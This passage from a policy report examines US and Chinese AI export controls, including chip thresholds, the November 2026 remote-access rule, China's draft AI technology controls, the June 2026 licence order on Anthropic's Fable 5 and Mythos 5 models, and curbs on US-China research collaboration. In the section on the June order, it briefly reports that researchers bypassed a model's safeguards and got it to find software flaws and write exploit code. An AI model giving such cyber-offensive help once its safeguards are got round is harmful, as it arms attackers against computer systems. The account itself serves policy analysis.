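Governments could keep developers' duties in place and pay most of the fixed costs of meeting them. A public test centre could examine a start-up's model for free, and a shared security team could answer alerts for twenty small companies at once. Several countries might run such a centre together, which would also give them their own experts to judge American and Chinese tests. A middle power that wants its developers to survive an agreement on limits should ask for funding for the centre before signing.

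## Designing export controls and rules on access

A government needs a rival's consent for an agreed limit, but it can impose an export control alone. It can also tighten the control, narrow it to fewer buyers or uses, or loosen it at any time. In 2026 the United States both loosened and tightened its controls on chips. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and began to judge applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof of sufficient supply in the United States and tests by an American third party. In November the department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The same rule repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from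 the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced.

### How a chip control works

A chip control starts with a performance threshold. American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold for data-centre chips is 4,800. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Companies design chips to stay below such thresholds, as Nvidia did when it built the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,400.

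Sellers need a licence to supply chips above the threshold to certain destinations and buyers. Officials can decide applications case by case or presume that they will refuse. Much of the tightening or loosening of controls comes from changing this presumption, which can open or close a market while the list of controlled goods stays the same.

A licence can also depend on what the buyer will do with the chip, even in a friendly country. These end-use rules apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by failing to ask.

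Finally, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American tools, so an AI chip made there can fall under American law without ever entering the United States. In December 2024 the United States added two more rules of this kind and put 140 entities on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Its stated goal was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

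### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips directly may still be able to rent them over the internet or buy them through a subsidiary in a country with looser rules. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences, after Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

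The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, responded on 31 May by telling sellers that a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it buys. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using the chips they had, but Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the bureau did not define the term.

The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts the renting of computing power. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes one on within a country, needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo. A data-centre operator that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Commercial recommender systems, such as those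 that suggest products in an online shop, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, counted across data centres that share their work over a network. That is about 760 H100s. Running for a year at typical training efficiency, they could perform roughly 10²⁵ operations, which is also the training threshold that Anthropic recommends for large developers.

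The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the seller files reports.

Suppose a Malaysian operator has 5,000 H100s and rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Those 1,000 have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the operator must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies, unless it cuts the Chinese share to about 750 processors. If it then wants another 1,000 for Malaysian hospitals and universities, it needs a licence for those as well, while an American company building a data centre nearby does not. American owners are probably easier for Washington to supervise, but the exemption gives them an advantage over local firms in five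 countries that are trying to build their own data centres.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, so one department is responsible for both subjects even though the talks officially exclude chip controls.

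### China's controls

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. The requirement covered buyers everywhere, so it also hurt carmakers that had no part in the dispute with Washington. In October 2025 China added controls on foreign-made goods, as the United States had already done. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to sell certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed case by case any application involving the most advanced chips or AI with military potential. China suspended the October measures the following month as part of a trade truce.

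On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Three months earlier, however, the authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, as Reuters reported at the time.

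Under the exemptions described in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not cover technology that developers have already published, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

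The draft treats providing a service differently from transferring technology, which is a sensible way to keep the controls narrow. But China would then allow access that can be revoked without restriction, while supervising the kind that makes foreign users more independent. A hospital in Jakarta that uses a Chinese model through a website can lose it overnight, whereas one that runs the model on its own servers keeps it whatever happens between governments. How much this matters will depend on how the rules treat open-source releases.

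| | American remote-access rule (2026) | Chinese rare-earth controls (2025) | Chinese draft on AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needs permission** | Chips for data centres that serve Chinese firms, and chips for five countries | Seven rare earths and their magnets | Transfers of 23 AI technologies, including the use of restricted models on foreign servers |
| **Reach over foreign-made goods** | Yes, however small the American share | From 0.1% of value, suspended in November 2025 | Not the main purpose |
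| **Main exemptions** | Recommender systems; American-owned buyers in the five countries | None at the start | Online services; published technology |
| **Notice** | Effective at once, with comments afterwards | Effective at once | A month for comments, but some exporters had to register at once |

### The case for controls

The most important safety argument for controls is that a country comfortably ahead can be more careful, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. If controls widen the lead, the leader has more time to test its AI systems before release.

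Controls also deny a rival's armed forces a tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage and disinformation among the military and intelligence uses it fears. Controlling chips is easier than controlling a dangerous model once it has been trained, because few companies can make the best chips, while the model is a file that fits on a disk. Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 article, though it competes with Chinese laboratories and so stands to gain from such controls.

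The argument about caution holds only if the leader uses its lead to be more cautious and the control does not raise enmity too much. In the model, the benefit of a wider lead disappears if enmity rises by the same proportion. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but an American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory, often only a few months behind or ahead, and an export control does not widen the gap between them.

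The military argument is stronger for some uses than for others. Large cyber operations may need a frontier model and thousands of processors to run it. Software that steers a drone needs far less, so a control on data-centre chips will hardly affect it.

### The case against

Export controls lead customers who fear losing a supplier to look for another one. Before the U.S. controls on AI chips, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy domestic chips, because Nvidia's were faster and came with software their engineers already knew. The controls gave Huawei a protected market that subsidies alone could hardly have created. If Huawei catches up, the United States will have lost chip sales and leverage.

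Controls also invite retaliation. The day after the December 2024 rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Both governments cited national security, and each could use the other's measures to justify further ones of its own.

Countries outside the dispute bear some of the cost. Restrictions on chips could expose weaknesses in Malaysia's data-centre boom, particularly in projects that depend on Chinese demand, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). Investors already had doubts about financing and returns. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) predicts that limits on serving Chinese customers will test Thailand's plans for 750 billion baht of data centres. Washington has also warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting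 their exports to the United States.

The new rule could help these countries as well as hurt them. A data centre full of Chinese customers does little for Malaysian AI, and the rule could free some processors for local developers. But local developers may not be able to pay what the Chinese tenants paid, and some of the buildings may never open without those tenants.

### What controls have done so far

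The controls have contributed to a severe shortage of computing power in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

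The gap between models has been far smaller than the fourteenfold difference between the two sites. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Better algorithms partly explain the small gap, as does distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Rented computing abroad has also been important, so the November rule may matter more than earlier ones.

Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). The effect on the American lead depends on how much each release improves on the last. If a yearly model were as good as two half-yearly ones, Moonshot's newest model would on average be six months old instead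 of three, so the lag would grow by about three months. If each release brought only the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at half its previous speed and fall further behind every year. The estimate is therefore hard to translate into a change in the national lead, and a company that wants looser controls has some reason to exaggerate.

There is also evidence that Chinese companies are substituting domestic chips for restricted ones. DeepSeek says that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Handling this traffic means running a finished model, which is easier to spread over many modest chips than training a new one. Chinese companies can therefore reserve their scarce Nvidia processors for training, so the controls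 still constrain them, but in a shrinking part of their work.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, measured the cost to American suppliers when their Chinese customers came under American export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and total losses were about $130 billion. The suppliers ended relationships with Chinese customers but did not find comparable new customers at home or in friendly countries, and their revenue and employment fell.

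The effect on Chinese innovation is less clear. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patent citations to measure how far the two countries had separated in each field of technology. In fields with more separation, Chinese companies filed more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This pattern suggests that the companies put considerable effort into replacing foreign technology, with disappointing business results. But the study covers technology in general and a period before the strictest chip controls. Patents are also a poor guide to the quality of AI models because developers leave many of their methods unpatented.

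On this evidence, controls can delay a rival by months, at a substantial cost to the country that imposes them. It is too early to know the November rule's effects, since existing data centres have until February to obtain licences.

### The June 2026 order on two AI models

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to AI models themselves, apparently for the first time. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a few partners that use it to defend computer systems.

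On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" wherever located (News Times, *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees.

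Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the notice at roughly 90 minutes, but neither of Anthropic's statements mentions such a deadline.

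The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including China's Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is correct, Chinese users could already get at home what the order withheld.

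The government later gave a brief account of its reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had conducted no review and said that a letter of this kind did not require one. Congress and the public have not seen the evaluation, so it is hard to judge whether officials knew something that Anthropic's tests missed.

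The government lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that losing the model had also weakened the cyber defences of American allies, but the first organisations to get it back were American. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

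Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more harmless requests to be refused. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. He had made a similar reservation in his letter of 26 June, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

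### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Using one for access to a model was new, and its legal basis is doubtful.

American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone must release the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's trained parameters, design or source code. The government could reply that a rival can copy a model's skills by asking it enough questions, a method called distillation. Yet the same rules exclude the machine-readable version of ordinary software from this kind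 of export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the bureau itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models can reportedly do, but applying that concern to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

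The November rule on remote access largely avoids the problem, because it controls the movement of chips and requires information only about how the data centre will use them.

The order also put pressure on developers to accept voluntary arrangements. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. Asked how the government could get the next developer to negotiate, Kessler said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal". By then, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

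The order showed other countries that Washington could remove a widely used product from their hospitals and banks in an evening. European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. The order may therefore have done more to promote sovereign AI than many subsidies. But fear is a poor basis for deciding what to build, because it favours copies of American models over the specialised systems that would make countries useful to each other.

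### Whether dependence restrains governments or arms them

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why countries that need each other can still do each other harm, although many economists and diplomats have hoped they would not. Global networks of money, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). The paper's examples include the pressure that kept Iranian banks out of SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments.

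Frontier models can give a government both a chokepoint and a way to monitor how people use them. The June order used the chokepoint, and Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity gives Washington a limited view of use. There are good reasons for the promise, but a foreign ministry would notice that Washington has both powers.

Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University scholar who worries about security being used as an excuse for restrictions, also offers a more hopeful idea, "symbiotic competition". Rivals keep competing, but each needs the other to survive and has reason to limit the competition.

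The events of autumn 2025 gave some support to both views. On 29 September the United States extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China announced its rule on foreign goods containing rare earths. By 10 November both governments had suspended their new measures for a year. Each could use the other's dependence against it, and the prospect of doing so persuaded both to stop.

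This restraint lasts only while neither side can replace what the other supplies. Every new control speeds up the search for replacements, so a government that uses its leverage often will eventually lose it. Refineries take years to build and cost far more outside China, and Huawei remains far behind Nvidia, so the restraint will probably last some years. A policy of ending all dependence as fast as possible would also end the restraint.

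A strong national company gives a middle power little leverage if another government can decide where the company sells. The Netherlands has an obvious chokepoint in ASML, but ASML's machines contain American technology, over which the United States claims authority. Middle powers should find out which of their products fall under foreign law before relying on those products in a dispute.

### Choices that reduce the harm

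An export control should cover the dangerous capability and as little else as possible. In June the government was worried about one model's ability to help find and exploit software flaws. It could have ordered Anthropic to block that kind of help for everyone, which is roughly what the new filter does. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model and answers the rest. Under such an order, ordinary users could still have used the model for writing and translation, and nobody would have had to prove their nationality. Before imposing a control, officials should also check whether the same capability is freely available elsewhere. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about this in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

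The same members asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order. Advance notice of chip controls lets buyers stockpile chips. Access to a model can't be stockpiled, but an attacker could still use the model in the days before the order takes effect. A reasonable compromise would be to give a few days' notice unless officials can describe an attack that might happen in that time. If they act without notice, the order should expire after perhaps two weeks unless they renew it and give the company written reasons.

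Private letters are fast, but other developers have to guess what is controlled. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in an existing holding category for new technologies. Every developer could then see what was covered. This would help smaller and foreign developers most, because large companies with lawyers in Washington can often find out anyway.

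Exemptions work better when they depend on conduct rather than nationality. Under the November rule, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia is exempt from the country licence if the seller reports on the sale. Washington could offer the same terms to any operator that opens its customer records to an auditor and allows chip counts. The risk would be slightly higher, since foreign owners are harder to punish, but local firms could compete on equal terms. Defenders of hospitals and power grids in allied countries should also have a standing exemption from orders like the one in June, so that they do not lose their tools during an attack.

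Governments can recognise a badly set control by its effects:

| Sign | Likely fault | How to turn the dial |
|---|---|---|
| The rival already has an equally good substitute | The control came too late or covers too little | Loosen it, or aim it at something the rival cannot replace |
| Chip orders surge in a country with few AI users | Buyers are passing chips on | Tighten checks on those buyers before restricting the whole country |
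| Manufacturers remove American or Chinese parts from ordinary products | The reach over foreign-made goods is too broad | Set a minimum share of parts and exempt civilian uses |
| The rival restricts a supply within days | The control has started a round of retaliation | Offer to suspend both measures |
| Buyers in friendly countries wait months for licences | Officials are checking too many harmless sales | Exempt buyers who have passed an audit |

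Thresholds also need a review date. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a Chinese company could do with 760 H100s next year what takes about 4,600 today, and the 12 million limit would no longer stop it. Faster chips will also push ordinary customers over the same limit with fewer machines. A bank's customer-service system could then need a licence while a capable training run did not. An annual review could correct both errors, and making the control expire without one would force the Bureau of Industry and Security to hold it. The bureau seems to need that pressure. As of July, it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, even though it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget by 147%.

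## Keeping scientific collaboration open

AI knowledge also passes between the United States and China through joint papers, doctoral students and laboratory visits, which chip controls do not cover. The American government may soon restrict these exchanges too. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed research-grant rules that would give political appointees the final say on awards, according to *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026). The rules would also bar scientists from spending federal money on joint work with China. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which summarises Washington Post reporting, says they would in effect extend to every agency the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law that bars NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with China. A stopgap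 law blocks the rules until 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

A bill introduced in Congress the same month would cover only blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. But according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the bill would rule out joint papers, data sharing and even joint supervision of students.

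Governments and universities have less drastic options. They can sort projects by sensitivity, exempt early-stage research, keep visas and joint funding predictable, and support bridge countries, which have strong research ties to both AI powers. How much effort they should put into preserving ties depends on how many remain and how much harm losing them would do.

### Fewer joint papers than expected

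In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) examined about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, recording which countries' researchers wrote papers together and which cited each other.

Simple counts of joint papers are misleading because countries that publish a lot have many joint papers with almost everyone. In 2021, Italy and France wrote 198 AI papers together, while Tunisia and France wrote 52. But relative to its size, Tunisia's tie to France was much closer, since France accounted for about 15% of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations that year and about 5% of Italy's 3,630.

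To find out how many joint papers each pair should have, Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks every country kept, on average, its real number of partner countries and joint papers, but its partners were otherwise random. Each pair then gets a score:

z = (actual joint papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

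Suppose Tunisia and France averaged 20 joint papers in the random networks, with a standard deviation of 10. Their actual 52 joint papers would give a z-score of 3.2. If Italy and France averaged 190 with a standard deviation of 60, their actual 198 joint papers would give a z-score of only 0.1. (These averages and standard deviations are invented.) Gallo and colleagues call a tie significant if its z-score averaged more than 2 from 2017 to 2021.

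By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had such ties with only 17, mostly neighbours and long-standing partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. The two countries had no significant tie with each other. They collaborated less than their size would predict, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021. Citations between them followed the same pattern.

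Although their collaboration is weaker than expected, the United States and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries since 2008. The number of joint papers kept rising, but the expected number rose faster. This shortfall began growing long before Washington's crackdown of 2018, so that policy cannot be the whole explanation. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports a similar pattern across disciplines, with little tendency for the two countries to collaborate and even less since 2015.

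### Which countries moved toward whom

Gallo and colleagues also tracked how the 30 countries that publish the most AI research moved in relation to the two poles between 2000 and 2021:

| Direction | Countries |
|---|---|
| Toward the United States, away from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Toward both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Toward China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
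| Toward China, with no clear trend for the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

The table shows how each country's ties changed, not how strong they are. India, for example, moved sharply away from the United States but still had a significant tie with it at the end. The six countries that moved toward both the United States and China are therefore only candidates for bridges between them, since a country can move closer to China and still have few ties there. A stricter statistical correction adds Australia to this group and keeps the original six.

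The analysis covers papers only through 2021, before ChatGPT and the strictest chip controls. Leading companies have also stopped publishing much of their frontier work, so the analysis is more informative about university research than about the laboratories that worry governments most.

### Signs of further separation since 2021

The share of machine learning papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links the fall in this branch of AI, which is behind today's models, to fewer joint papers by Americans and Chinese. Chinese researchers also need foreign partners less than they did. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), authors in China led 40% of the articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large American publisher of computer science,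 double the share in 2020.

The number of internationally co-authored papers can grow even as their share of all papers falls. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) counts about 604,000 Chinese papers in all fields in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. The number with foreign co-authors rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, but their share fell from 23% to 18% because purely domestic papers more than doubled.

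The share fell least, by three to six percentage points, in fields with military uses, such as computer science and engineering, and most in psychology, nursing and dentistry. Simon and Wagner (2025), however, found that joint papers with Americans fell by some 20%, especially in the most sensitive areas of engineering. Both findings could be true if Chinese engineers replaced American partners with others. According to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, joint American and Chinese work on critical technologies peaked in 2019, and Chinese researchers have since turned to other partners, though the United States remains the largest. This supports the view that the restrictions have led Chinese engineers to change partners more than they have isolated them.

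Language models are another possible cause, besides politics. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) suggests that they may now do some of the English editing that foreign co-authors used to do.

### Where the researchers went

Most of the established Chinese AI researchers in the United States have stayed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment tracked 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations and had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had moved elsewhere, KrASIA reports. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) concludes that America's strength in AI depends on Chinese talent.

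But these researchers already had careers in the country when relations soured, whereas students can more easily go elsewhere. Chemistry World's *US–China tensions appear to be damaging countries' science, analysis finds* describes an economics paper's finding that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend American doctoral programmes. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years. American laboratories could therefore keep nearly all their senior Chinese researchers and still run short of people to succeed them.

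### What broken ties cost

The best evidence on the harm from restricting scientific collaboration comes from medicine and biology. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to investigate undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 its inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that it ended in 2022. According to *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), the campaign openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen.

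*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a much larger group. It compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with scientists in other foreign countries. The difference-in-differences method it used assumes that without the investigations both groups would have changed in the same proportion.

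Before 2019, the papers that a scientist with Chinese co-authors published in a year received 384 citations in total, on average. From 2019 to 2021, they received 147. The comparison group's average also fell, from 114 to 48, because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. If the first group's average had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 161. The actual figure was about 9% lower than that, or 10% after Jia and colleagues adjusted for differences between the scientists.

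The number of papers barely changed. The citation loss began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was no worse at universities with publicly reported investigations than elsewhere. Scientists did not make up for the loss by working more with other countries. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether the papers got worse or other researchers became reluctant to cite them, but their interviews suggest some real damage, since several scientists had lost access to students, laboratories or machines in China.

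Researchers in China lost out too. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, citations to the first group fell by 6% relative to the second, and its number of papers in top journals fell by about 9%. A rough extrapolation implies that China published about 60,000 papers in top journals in 2021, when it would otherwise have published 72,000. This estimate is much less certain, and Aghion and colleagues mention a similar study that found considerably smaller effects. They also find that Chinese science continued its general rise. The policy therefore delayed a rival's progress only modestly.

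American scientists who worked with Chinese colleagues also lost federal funding. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had Chinese co-authors with 13,685 who had other foreign co-authors. Those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding per year after 2018. Scientists who switched topics avoided much of the loss, but switching did not protect those who were of Asian descent, early in their careers or working in sensitive fields. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others.

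All three designs support a causal reading because they compare similar people before and after a sudden change. Their estimates could still be wrong if something else, such as China's pandemic rules, affected only the people with the broken ties. None of the three measures the loss in AI specifically.

Citation comparisons between joint and single-country papers are weaker evidence. Shih and Wagner (2024), in *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, report that joint American and Chinese papers are cited more than papers from either country alone. A 2024 paper by AlShebli and colleagues, which Gallo and colleagues cite, reaches the same conclusion for AI. But good researchers tend to choose good partners, and a paper with authors in two countries has two home audiences, so the extra citations may owe little to the collaboration itself.

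### The case for restriction

These studies measure the harm done by restrictions but not the thefts that restrictions may have prevented. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) reports that the Justice Department saw some link to China in about 60% of all trade-secret cases. CSIS reports that the NIH inquiry found scholars had misreported or omitted foreign support, and that at least 54 lost their jobs. An undisclosed salary from abroad matters even if nobody steals anything, because the funder cannot tell who else has a claim on the work.

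AI makes scientific collaboration riskier because the same method can often serve a hospital or an army. Under China's policy of "civil-military fusion", officials look for military uses in civilian research. Chinese scientists may also be unable to refuse a request from the security services, particularly if they have family in China. An American could share code in good faith with a Chinese colleague who intends to protect it but can't keep it from the security services.

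However, broad rules protect poorly against these dangers. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), by the editor of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence that the campaign had uncovered transfers of trade secrets. Many of its cases concerned paperwork. More secrets may have leaked than were detected, since successful spies leave few traces. But a security officer who has to examine every dentistry paper with a Chinese co-author has less time for the drone laboratory. Scientists who fear punishment for honest mistakes also have a reason not to report contacts they should. A short list of forbidden subjects, strictly enforced, would probably protect more secrets and hinder research less.

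### Sorting projects by sensitivity

Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose sorting research into three categories based on what kind of harm could result, how likely it is and how serious it would be. Research is green, or open, if all three risks are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two are high or the consequences alone would be catastrophic. Scientific societies would help define the categories, and university security officers would decide yellow cases in consultation with government agencies.

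The scheme needs changing before it can work for AI. Wagner and Simon sort whole fields and take their red category largely from existing government lists. One of those lists simply says "artificial intelligence", so a crop-disease detector could end up beside a weapon. Universities would do better to sort individual projects. The table gives one possible sorting:

| Joint project | Main worry | Category | Condition |
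|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising crop diseases in photographs | Very little | Green | None |
| Mathematical theory of how neural networks learn | Distant uses | Green | Publish everything |
| Tests of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice | The test questions could themselves help an attacker | Yellow | Share methods and scores, keep the questions at home |
| Cheaper training of very large models | Helps a rival get around chip controls | Yellow | Agree in advance what to publish |
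| Coordinating groups of armed drones | Direct military use | Red | No joint work |

The yellow category is the hardest to apply. Wagner and Simon reserve it for allies in one passage, but elsewhere they want Americans to seek out foreign partners, including Chinese ones, in fields where those partners lead. A university cannot follow both instructions. Judging each project by what it would share outside the laboratory makes more sense, because a Chinese partner who sees only test scores learns less than an ally with the full code.

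### Early-stage research and lasting rules

A 1985 US presidential directive, NSDD-189, already states that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify whatever it needs to control. Scientists can then look up whether a subject is classified instead of guessing.

In AI, "early-stage" is hard to define, since companies can put a new training method into a product within months. A more practical test is whether both partners intend to publish their full results. If they do, China can read the results anyway, so the remaining risk is in what the partners share during the project. An exemption could therefore cover any project that publishes its results, provided that the partners exchange no unpublished model weights and give no access to restricted computers. Controls on technology transfer would still apply to everything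 else.

Rules also have to last as long as the research. A doctorate takes about five years, and the scientists whom Jia and colleagues interviewed complained of constantly changing regulations. They felt that they had to choose between federal money and their Chinese partners, even where the law allowed both. Researchers at Fudan University want clearly defined boundaries as well, according to Chen. A government could provide them in this order:

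1. It publishes the red list and the reasons for each entry.
2. A university registers each yellow project and gets an answer within, say, 60 days.
3. Approval lasts until the grant ends, unless officials find a new and specific danger.
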